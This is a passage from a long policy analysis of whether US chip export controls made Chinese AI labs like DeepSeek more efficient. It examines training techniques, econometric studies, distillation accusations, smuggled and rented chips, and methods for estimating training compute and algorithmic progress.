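| Training without tensor parallelism | Traffic inside a server | Yes, by slowing the H800's links | Other ways of dividing a model among chips |
| Software for Huawei chips | Reliance on Nvidia | Largely | Existing methods for overlapping traffic and arithmetic |
| DualPipe and reserved processing units | Time spent waiting for data | Partly | Earlier scheduling methods |
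| Four-server limit | Traffic between servers | Mostly not | A similar limit in V2 |
| Mixture of experts | Arithmetic | No | Google research from 2017 to 2021 |
| Latent and compressed attention | Memory, and arithmetic on long texts | No | Google's multi-query attention (2019) |
| 8-bit training | Time and memory | No | Nvidia's own software |

The techniques best explained by the controls keep chips busy, so a lab gets more FLOP out of each chip-hour. They do not make algorithms more efficient in the sense used so far, because a model still needs the same number of FLOP to train. They would therefore not show up on a graph of capability against training compute. They weaken the link between the number of chips a lab has and the compute it can get from them, which matters because export controls restrict chips. Mixture of experts lets a lab reach a given capability with fewer operations,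 but the evidence that the controls led to it is among the weakest.

### Did scarcity cause the gains?

In January 2025, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argued that "scarcity fosters innovation". On this view, American engineers with plenty of computing power feel less pressure to use it well, and Chinese companies developed efficient training methods as a direct result of the controls. John Bansemer and Kyle Miller of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, more cautiously wrote that limits on computing had "likely catalysed" some of DeepSeek's innovations, such as those in memory management and synthetic data. Neither example fits closely, because the H800's memory was not restricted and a lab needs chips to generate synthetic data.

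DeepSeek's engineers provide better evidence that the scarcity was real. Zhao and colleagues write that the network they designed for V3 could in theory have connected 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" held the cluster to just over 2,000. They add that testing each technique at full scale would have cost too much, so the team tried each one extensively on small models, adjusted it briefly at larger scale, and combined them all in a single run. Barnett expected researchers to work this way under scarcity, but no lab could afford to test every idea at full scale.

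Scarcity may also explain why DeepSeek adopted some existing methods early. Nvidia's software had supported 8-bit training for some time, but according to Zhao and colleagues, no open large model had used it before V3. A lab with chips to spare can skip 8-bit training and avoid the extra engineering and the risk of a failed run. DeepSeek's early adoption would then be the response Lucas described rather than induced innovation. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish little about their training, so outsiders cannot tell whether DeepSeek adopted these methods before they did or was only the first to write about them.

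American labs have become more efficient without being subject to chip controls. Google researchers did much of the early work on mixture of experts, and Anthropic credits better algorithms with much of the recent improvement in its models. As Salter's objection implies, American labs had their own reasons to save compute.

DeepSeek also had unusual advantages. In testimony to the US House of Representatives' science committee, Gregory Allen traced some of its methods to High-Flyer, whose engineers had experience of machine learning and of using computing hardware efficiently. High-Flyer had bought a large stock of A100 chips before the controls, so DeepSeek did not begin from extreme scarcity. Zhao and colleagues place V3 in a tradition of low-cost design that includes Fire-Flyer, an earlier cluster built from A100s. If the engineers were already economising on hardware before the controls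 began in October 2022, a simple comparison of DeepSeek with a typical American lab will wrongly attribute those earlier habits to the controls.

A lack of money may also have made Chinese labs more efficient. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes their focus on efficiency to export controls, weaker domestic chips and far less capital than their American competitors have. A start-up that can't afford 100,000 chips has to economise whether or not it may legally buy them. But money may have mattered less than chips at DeepSeek, whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called the chip embargo the company's main constraint.

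Supporters and opponents of the controls can both cite Liang's remark, because a shortage can make a lab more efficient and still leave it with weaker models than it would otherwise have built. In the earlier worked example, the restricted lab's algorithms had to improve sixfold a year instead of threefold to cancel the restriction. Nothing in DeepSeek's reports suggests that the controls caused an improvement on that scale. Allen sees some merit in the claim that the controls failed to restrain China's AI sector, but rejects the idea that DeepSeek's success shows advanced AI doesn't need huge numbers of leading chips.

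### Studies of export controls and innovation

Economists usually try to isolate the effect of a policy with a method called difference-in-differences:

effect of the policy = (change in the affected group) − (change in a comparable unaffected group)

The method assumes that without the policy, both groups would have changed by the same amount. The two most relevant studies apply it to Chinese companies and reach opposite conclusions, though both deal mainly with restrictions that predate the chip controls.

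Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, studied a 2007 US rule on goods with military uses. The draft rule covered 77 product categories, 18 of which the US government dropped after a review. Liu and colleagues compared Chinese companies that had imported the controlled products with companies that had imported only the dropped ones. The controls reduced the value of the affected companies' imports of these goods from the United States by 89.5 per cent. These companies' spending on research and development rose by 49.1 per cent and their patent applications by 41.3 per cent. Among Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods, patent applications in related technologies more than quadrupled.

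The dropped products make a better comparison group than most, because the government had considered controlling them too. But officials chose which to drop based partly on military usefulness and partly on whether other countries sold them, so the dropped and controlled products may have differed in other ways. Patents and research spending are also imperfect measures of efficiency, because a company that has to reinvent a part it used to import will spend more on research and may file more patents without producing anything better than before.

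*Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) examined the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology. The study matched Chinese companies added to the list between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted companies in the same sector that had similar patent records. Listing reduced patent applications by 9.9 per cent, or by 14 per cent after adjusting for quality. The whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors, while patenting by the others held steady or rose.

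These findings are compatible if losing an input encourages a company to innovate while losing contact with foreign researchers makes innovation harder. The chip controls mainly took away an input and left Chinese labs free to read American papers and use American open-source software, so their position is closer to that of the importers in 2007. But AI chips are also research equipment. A factory that loses an imported machine tool can usually still run its laboratory, while an AI lab with fewer chips has less compute for experiments. The positive effect in the 2007 study could therefore overstate how much chip controls encourage innovation.

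A third study, *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025), compared patent filings in fields affected by US technology restrictions with filings in other fields. American applications in China fell by 12 to 40 per cent, but applications by Chinese inventors at home did not change significantly.

Most research on the chip controls has not measured their effect on the efficiency of Chinese labs. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, used monthly trade data from 2017 to August 2024 and found that successive US measures cut American chip exports to China by 21 per cent. Exports of chip-making equipment from other countries to China rose by 66 per cent, which illustrates how buyers can respond to a restriction by switching suppliers. The 21 per cent is an average over broad categories of chips, so it is a poor measure of the change in supply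 of the best AI chips.

*Hardware Restrictions and AI Competition*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that AI benchmark performance improved after successive restrictions on Nvidia's chips. But scores have risen after almost any date since 2022, so the improvement alone is weak evidence of an effect. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) compares how often developers copied language-model projects with how often they copied other projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in the weeks around four US policy dates. However, ChatGPT was released less than two months after the October 2022 controls and drew developers everywhere to language models. Copying a project also indicates interest in it more than efficient research.

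### What a valid comparison would need

The ideal comparison group would be labs with the same money, talent and access to published research as the Chinese labs, but no limit on the chips they could buy. Smaller labs outside China, such as Mistral in France, would be a better comparison than OpenAI and Google, which have much more capital than the Chinese labs. Suppose Chinese labs' algorithms improved threefold a year before the controls and fourfold a year afterwards. The controls would be a plausible cause if labs like Mistral stayed at threefold, but would probably explain none of the change if those labs sped up by the same amount.

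Comparing Chinese labs with each other would remove some other differences. Researchers could compare labs that had large stocks of chips in October 2022 with labs that had few, or labs that rent computing abroad with labs that don't. Labs with more chips may also have better engineers, so researchers would have to track how each lab's efficiency changed over time rather than compare labs at a single point. Even then, the estimates would be imprecise because there are only a handful of serious labs.

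Copying also complicates the comparison. DeepSeek releases much of its software, and labs in other countries can use it within weeks. If they do, they become more efficient too, and the comparison will understate the effect of the controls. Studying who used each method first, rather than who uses it now, would reduce this problem, but the study would have to allow for the secrecy of the large American labs.

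Nvidia replaced the H800, which had slow links between chips, with the H20, which was slow at arithmetic. This switch allows a sharper test of whether scarcity directs research. If it does, Chinese labs that depended on the H800 should have focused on reducing traffic between chips, and those that later had to train on the H20 should have shifted towards reducing arithmetic. Small labs elsewhere could buy the H100 throughout, so they should show no such shift.

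## Distillation, copying and overseas chips: keeping up without better algorithms

A lab can look efficient without having found better algorithms. It can copy methods that others developed, train on a stronger model's answers, or use chips that outsiders don't count. Analysts usually judge efficiency by plotting models' capability against their training compute and looking for models above the trend. Any of these three practices will put a lab's models above it.

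The effects multiply:

apparent efficiency = A × D × (C / M)

A is the efficiency of the lab's methods relative to those behind the leader's model, D is the factor by which distillation cuts the compute the lab needs, C is the compute it used, and M is outsiders' estimate of C. Suppose a restricted lab matches the leader's 10^26 FLOP model, and outsiders estimate that it used 10^25 FLOP (M). The lab seems ten times as efficient. But if it really used 2 × 10^25 FLOP (C), and distillation cut its needs by a factor of 2.5 (D), its methods are only twice as efficient (A). If its model also came out eight months later, ordinary algorithmic progress of threefold a year would account for that factor of two, even if the lab had invented nothing itself.

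### Copied methods

Copying does reduce the compute a model needs, so the model's point on the plot is correct. Analysts are wrong only if they credit the efficiency gain to the lab's own research, because another lab paid for the experiments.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether labs with a tenth of the compute of frontier labs can compete with them. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI identifies three ways for compute-poor labs to keep up: innovating faster than their rivals, replicating their rivals' innovations, and using their rivals' models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps compute-poor labs more than compute-rich ones. If both get twice as much out of every operation, a tenfold gap in effective compute remains tenfold.

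On this test, Epoch AI expects little from faster innovation. Compute-poor labs can risk trying unproven methods because a failed run costs them less, but most big advances, including scaling laws and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI. Those companies can run more experiments and pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

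Replication can be quick even when the original developer reveals little. Within seven months of Google DeepMind unveiling AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team had built a rival, RoseTTAFold, from a general description of the design. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 per cent on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2, and used roughly half the compute. Reasoning models spread in a similar way after OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, partly because other labs now knew that the idea worked. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP and speculates that o1 took ten times as much.

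Epoch AI nevertheless doubts that replication can offset a tenfold gap. Even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would move further ahead in that time. MiniMax and Z.ai also spend most of their research compute on experiments, which they could largely skip if copying were enough.

Compute-rich labs also learn methods from the restricted ones. American researchers read DeepSeek's papers, and staff move in both directions. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent US developers building products on Chinese open models. Copying therefore raises the whole trend line on the plot as well as the restricted lab's position relative to it.

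### Training on a stronger model's answers

Strictly, distillation means training a student model to match the probabilities a teacher model assigns to every possible next fragment of text. Most people now use the word more loosely to mean training on the text the teacher produces, which any customer can collect.

Distillation makes a model more capable while adding little to its compute total, because that total leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. The transfer itself takes little compute. Suppose a lab collects 100 billion fragments of text from a teacher that uses 100 billion parameters for each one. The teacher needs about 2 × 10^22 FLOP to write them, and a student built like DeepSeek-V3 needs about the same to learn from them. Each amount is less than 1 per cent of the compute used in V3's final training run. Even a rule like the EU's, which counts compute for generating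 synthetic data, would therefore miss nearly all of the teacher's contribution. Adding the teacher's whole training run to the student's total would overstate that contribution, since the teacher has other uses and can teach any number of students.

DeepSeek provided some of the best public evidence on how much a student model can learn. It trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on 800,000 examples prepared with R1, about 4 billion fragments of text. Epoch AI compares the results on three benchmarks: AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students; MATH, a set of mostly easier competition problems; and GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions at postgraduate level.

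| Model | Parameters used per fragment | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The apparent benefit of distillation depends heavily on the test. The smallest student keeps 86 per cent of its teacher's score on MATH but only 36 per cent on AIME, and its GPQA score is not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Without distillation, a model would need several times as much pretraining compute to reach the same score on GPQA, and several orders of magnitude more on MATH. An analyst who plotted only MATH scores would mistake distillation for a huge advance in algorithms.

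There is less evidence on broader capability. The open model OLMo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as much text. Its developers used distillation along with other techniques, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold reduction as an upper limit on distillation's contribution. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time, but mini models often do much worse on questions that require wide knowledge.

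Epoch AI tentatively concludes from this that distillation can bring a compute-poor lab close to the broad capabilities of frontier models with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. A lab interested in one narrow skill can save much more. Labs still need to do their own large-scale reinforcement learning to build models that reason well in many settings, and a frontier lab can prevent others from distilling its strongest model by not giving them access to it.

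### The accusations of 2026

American labs had suspected for some time that Chinese competitors were training on their models' outputs. In February 2026, according to the law and policy journal Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions in order to collect outputs.

The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid training rival models without permission. Anthropic linked the accounts to the three labs through technical records, and in some cases other companies had seen the same activity.

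Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek. At 10,000 fragments of text per exchange, the figure AI researcher Nathan Lambert suggests, MiniMax would have collected more than 100 billion fragments and DeepSeek about 1.5 billion. Lambert thinks 100 billion could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training. DeepSeek's total is less than half of what the lab used to teach the Qwen models, so Anthropic's evidence does little to explain why DeepSeek, the lab best known for efficiency, is so efficient. However, DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, where a small amount of text may help more, and Anthropic could count only the traffic it detected on its own models.

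Anthropic also argued that observers who don't know about distillation wrongly take Chinese labs' rapid progress as proof that innovation can defeat export controls. This is a sound point about measurement, although Anthropic supports the controls and competes with the labs it accused. It also argued that chip controls limit distillation, because large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. This second argument is less convincing for ordinary training on collected answers, which needs less than 1 per cent of V3's compute even with 100 billion fragments. It is more plausible when a lab uses a frontier model to write or grade tasks for reinforcement learning, because the student model has to attempt each task many times.

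That spring, the US State Department sent a cable asking American diplomats to raise distillation with foreign governments, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as the three labs Anthropic had accused, and wrote that the six had extracted billions of fragments since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' AI development, and DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data.

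The agencies list a dozen American models that they say DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1, but most of them came out after DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Claude 3.7, for example, came out in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. These later models could have contributed to later versions of V3 and R1, but not to the original V3, whose cost was in dispute. The agencies' claim that Moonshot used GPT-4o data for Kimi K2 and a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3 is easier to reconcile with the release dates.

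China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and attributed the country's progress to scientific self-reliance, Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*. Privately, however, Chinese officials had told American counterparts in Chengdu in July that distillation was a standard technique, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments.

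Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, and Chinese researchers have written about it openly. For the same article, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In one 2024 case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training a Qwen model. They warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

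### How much of the capability is home-grown?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disputed this and described distillation as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The two positions may be closer than they seem. Because efficiency gains multiply, their shares are best compared on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, distillation accounts for more than half of a tenfold gain if it reduces the compute needed by a factor of more than about 3.2 (the square root of ten). Epoch AI's "several times" could be above or below that threshold. A twofold saving would explain 30 per cent of the gain, and a fivefold saving 70 per cent. Across this range, a substantial gain of at least twofold still needs another explanation.

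An analyst quoted by Osmonbekov credits more efficient attention methods for Chinese labs' success. The methods in DeepSeek-V4 save the most on long texts, so they better explain why Chinese models are cheap to run than why they give good answers.

A lab could settle the question for one of its own models by training it twice, with and without the outputs of American models. Outsiders have to rely on indirect methods. Some researchers compare the words and phrases that different models overuse, and DeepSeek seems from these comparisons to have switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI is unsure how far to trust such comparisons, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's. The outputs of American models also circulate on the public web, so a model can pick up another model's style even if its developer didn't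 collect those outputs on purpose.

Testing a model on new and unusual tasks is probably more informative. A student model that learned narrow skills from a teacher model should fall behind on subjects its training examples didn't cover, whereas better algorithms should help on almost all tasks. This test would not perfectly distinguish distillation from better algorithms, because a lab can also train its own model too narrowly.

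### Chips missing from the count

Uncounted chips put a model too far to the left on the plot, because analysts underestimate the compute it used.

This matters less for open models. Outsiders can calculate V3's training compute from its parameter count and the amount of text DeepSeek says it used, wherever the chips were. Hidden chips could make V3 look more efficient than it was only if DeepSeek understated the amount of text or left out other training. The problem is bigger for closed models, because outsiders may have to estimate compute from a company's known chips. It is also bigger when people compare a country's chip supply with its best models, as they usually do when they judge export controls.

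*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, adds up the AI chips available to Chinese organisations from every source. It converts each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's.

| Source of chips | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal foreign purchases | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
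| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A count of only legal purchases and domestic production would miss more than half of the total. Nearly half of the legal purchases are A100s, A800s and H800s that Chinese companies bought before the rules covered them, so a count of only recent sales would miss those too.

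ChinaTalk also estimated how much compute Chinese companies need to train and run their models, and again arrived at about 2.8 million. The analyst warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

Estimates of even the legal purchases differ. ChinaTalk puts sales of the A800 and H800 at about 240,000 chips, while *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the think tank CSIS, puts them at 790,000. CSIS projected that China would have about 4.6 million AI chips by the end of 2025, against 14.3 million for the United States. It left out smuggled chips and foreign clouds, so China's total is too low. But it also counted each slow H20 as a full chip, which overstates China's computing power.

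Smuggling is hard to measure because most of it presumably goes undetected. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of the compute inside China. It combines two estimates. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents allegedly diverted, according to court cases and press investigations, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. It assumes that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, but the true share could be from a tenth to four-fifths. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each is likely to sell. The two medians, 530,000 and 700,000, are reasonably close.

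Trade statistics provide a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in server exports to China. Restricted chips were still appearing in China in late 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), two Chinese firms installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, in a Shanghai data centre.

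Rented chips are the largest uncertainty. Renting them, unlike smuggling them, was generally legal before the rule of November 2026. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) puts the total between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure includes everything on the world market that frontier labs had not reserved, and King thinks the truth is probably near the lower one. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 Blackwell chips (roughly 37,000 H100-equivalents) through a Japanese provider.

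The distance to China should matter little for training on this rented compute, because the chips in a training run mainly exchange data with one another inside the data centre. ChinaTalk nevertheless doubts that Chinese labs can use much of it for large training runs, because of delays in sending data over long distances. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. If so, an analyst who counted only the two companies' chips in China would greatly overestimate the models' efficiency.

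Measured compute can also change when no lab has gained a chip. On 30 April 2026, Epoch AI added its estimates of smuggled chips to its public data on who owns AI compute. Adding 660,000 H100-equivalents to ChinaTalk's figures for legal and domestic chips, for instance, would raise the total by nearly half. A researcher comparing Chinese models with Chinese compute before and after such a revision would find that China's apparent efficiency had dropped by about a third.

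### When access closes

Distillation requires access to stronger models, and uncounted chips help a lab only while it can still reach them. Both kinds of access narrowed in 2026. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the US government and American labs clamping down at the same time on practices that Chinese developers had long relied on. The three security agencies advised American companies to look for suspicious usage, share their findings and subtly degrade answers to suspected distillers.

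The lab in the opening example used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, half of it uncounted, and distillation made each operation worth 2.5 times as much. If it loses both the uncounted compute and distillation, its next model will have a fifth of the effective compute it would otherwise have had. That is a loss of about eight months of progress at the twelvefold yearly growth assumed in earlier examples. The lab's declared compute and algorithms would be unchanged, but its apparent efficiency would fall from ten times the rival's to twice, and compute would seem to have become a better predictor of capability. A forecaster who had attributed the factor of ten to the lab's engineering skill would expect far too much of the new model.

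The lab would try to make up for the loss, and would start before the rules took effect. A major Chinese cloud provider discussed locking in overseas capacity before Washington tightened its rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad* (2026), which relies on a Reuters story with three unnamed sources. This is what we would expect from Lucas's tax-credit example. Compute rented in such a rush would temporarily make a lab look stronger than its long-run supply would justify.

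Distillers can adapt quickly too. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A lab that lost access could still use the models it had already trained as teachers, though they would pass on little of what newer frontier models can do. It would also have more reason to invest in its own reinforcement learning and algorithms. Tan points out that restricting cloud access could likewise push China to make more of its own chips, and that Washington can use this measure only once.

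## Estimating the compute efficiency of Chinese and US models, 2023 to 2026

To show that a Chinese lab is ten times as efficient as an American one, an analyst has to know how much compute each lab used and how capable their models are. DeepSeek publishes enough to work out fairly precisely how much compute its V3 model used. Outsiders have had to guess the figure for most American models, and in December 2026 Anthropic revealed that the guesses about its own models had generally been too high.

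### Counting the operations in a training run

The simplest estimate uses the size of the model and the amount of text it trained on:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters used per fragment × fragments of text

The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. To process a fragment, the model does one multiplication and one addition for each parameter it uses. Working out how to adjust those parameters takes about four more operations each. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per fragment and trained on 14.8 trillion fragments, which gives

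6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This estimate leaves out the work of comparing each fragment with earlier text. DeepSeek's engineers estimated that training V3 took about 250 billion operations per fragment, rather than the 222 billion the formula implies. Their figure would raise the total to 3.7 × 10^24 operations. Counting all 671 billion of V3's parameters, including the experts that are inactive for any given fragment, is a much worse mistake. It gives 6 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high.

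The other method starts from the hardware:

training FLOP = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. V3's pretraining took 2.664 million H800-hours, or 9.6 × 10^9 chip-seconds. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* takes the chip's peak to be 1.5 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, so DeepSeek's cluster could have done at most 1.4 × 10^25 operations in that time. Epoch AI divided the first estimate, 3.3 × 10^24 operations, by this maximum to get a utilisation of 23 per cent. Multiplying the maximum by 23 per cent therefore gives the first estimate again, and isn't an independent check on it.

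Checking the estimate properly requires a utilisation figure from another source. Denain and Wu, in their study of research budgets, used a typical range of 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining. With those values the hardware method gives between 2.2 and 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and the first estimate falls well within that range. The hardware method also shows that, in the chip-hours it reported, DeepSeek could not have done much more than four times the work it described. Both sets of numbers come from DeepSeek, so the check can't rule out that the company misreported both in a consistent way, but Epoch AI found no evidence that it had. Epoch AI was more puzzled by the run's high cost. Utilisation was an unremarkable 23 per cent, probably because a mixture-of-experts model is hard to spread over many chips.

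DeepSeek-R1 needed further compute for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek did not publish the amount, so Epoch AI estimated it by assuming 8,000 training steps, with 1,024 questions per step, 64 attempts at each question and an average of 4,000 tokens (fragments of text) per attempt. That comes to about 2 trillion tokens. Each token took about eight operations per active parameter, four to write it and four to learn from it. (Writing normally takes two, but V3's attention method does a lot of extra arithmetic on long answers.) The result is about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* puts at roughly 20 per cent of the compute used to pretrain V3. The number of questions per step is a guess based on DeepSeek's earlier work, and half as many would halve the estimate. A second round of reinforcement learning could have doubled it. Either way, R1's total, including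 V3's pretraining, stays close to 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

For closed models, analysts have to estimate training compute from indirect evidence. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* bases its figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on comments from Anthropic that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars, which is consistent with anything from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Epoch AI estimated 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP from the model's benchmark scores.

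It is sensible to estimate a model's compute from its scores, but the estimate should not be used to measure efficiency, because it already depends on assuming that the model was about as efficient as others, gaining a similar amount of capability from each operation. If Anthropic was unusually good at training models, this method would overestimate its compute, and a Chinese rival would then look more efficient by comparison.

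### From compute and capability to efficiency

Once an analyst has a compute figure F and a capability score C for each model, the rest is short. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that

C = k × ln(F) + b

where k is the gain in capability from more compute and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, the paper compares models of different sizes that share a training recipe. It can then calculate b for any model whose score and compute are known. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k).

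The paper had enough data on only three model families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to the score. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Since exp(0.297/0.168) is about 6, the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about 6 each year.

The same equation compares two labs. The efficiency of model 1 relative to model 2 is

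(F₂/F₁) × exp((C₁ − C₂)/k)

Suppose a Chinese lab uses a tenth of its rival's compute and its model scores 0.3 lower, a gap equal to about six and a half months of progress at the frontier. If k is 0.168, the Chinese lab is 1.7 times as efficient as its rival. But the three Llama families gave values of k from 0.12 to 0.20. At 0.20 the Chinese lab is 2.2 times as efficient, and at 0.12 it is slightly less efficient than its rival. The value of 0.12 comes from Llama 3.1 alone, so whether the Chinese lab is more or less efficient depends on four models from one American company. The paper treats that value as suspect but reports finding no good reason to exclude it.

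### Three, six or sixty times a year

Two models rarely come out on the same day, so a fair comparison also has to account for the progress that all labs made between the two releases. Published estimates of the rate of that progress vary greatly.

| Estimate | What it compares | Yearly fall in the compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining of models from 2012 to 2023 | About 3x |
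| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, December 2025 | Models at the frontier of capability | 6x (range 1x to 50x) |
| The same paper | The models with the best algorithms at each date | 9x (range 3x to 40x) |
| An informal analysis, December 2025 | The least compute that had reached a fixed score, 2023 to 2025 | 16x (median) or 57x (weighted mean) |

Much of the spread comes from what each estimate includes. The 2024 study covered only pretraining, so it left out gains from reinforcement learning and everything else labs do to a model afterwards. The December 2025 estimates use benchmark scores, which also reflect those gains.

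They also measure different things. The frontier rate measures how fast the leaders' methods improve. The informal analysis measured catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach a given score falls once somebody has reached it. Followers can copy and distil, so catch-up should be faster. Because distillation is part of catch-up, the informal analysis included distilled models, while *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tried to exclude them.

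The informal analysis used scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, whose index averages ten benchmarks. For each of several score levels, it identified the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. The slopes ranged from about 2x a year at one level to nearly 30,000x a year at another. Because the slopes vary so much, their average depends heavily on how one weights the levels. The analysis gave an overall estimate of 20x a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2x to 200x.

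A critic objected that the result depended on two wasteful models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used large amounts of compute to make up for mediocre algorithms. If the first model to reach a score is wasteful, the next one will look like a breakthrough. For example, Grok 3 was the first to reach one of the score levels, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with probably much less compute, but algorithms had not improved that much in a week.

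The objection was only partly right. When the analyst left both models out, the weighted mean fell from 57x to 44x but the median stayed at 16x, and the critic withdrew the claim that the models were the main cause. The two disagreed less in their forecasts than about the method. The critic predicted that the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2 would fall thirteenfold within a year of its release, and the analyst predicted a twentyfold fall.

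Other biases in the catch-up figure are harder to remove. Later models reason at length before answering, so they replace some training compute with inference compute, which the calculation leaves out. The analyst's sanity check, a comparison of two Alibaba models, shows another bias. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about a tenth of the compute, which implies that efficiency improved at a rate of roughly 40x a year. But Alibaba had trained the newer model partly on the outputs of its own larger models, whose compute isn't in the total.

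At the other extreme, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models themselves, so they did not have to guess how much compute was used. They combined the published training recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public text collections of each year, using up to 10^19 FLOP per run, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better model recipes by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or less than twofold a year. The experiments leave out post-training and the labs' unpublished methods, and Gundlach and colleagues' work on scale suggests that some improvements have little effect on models this small. Nobody has run the same experiment at 10^25 FLOP, so the gap between a twofold and a sixfold rate remains unexplained.

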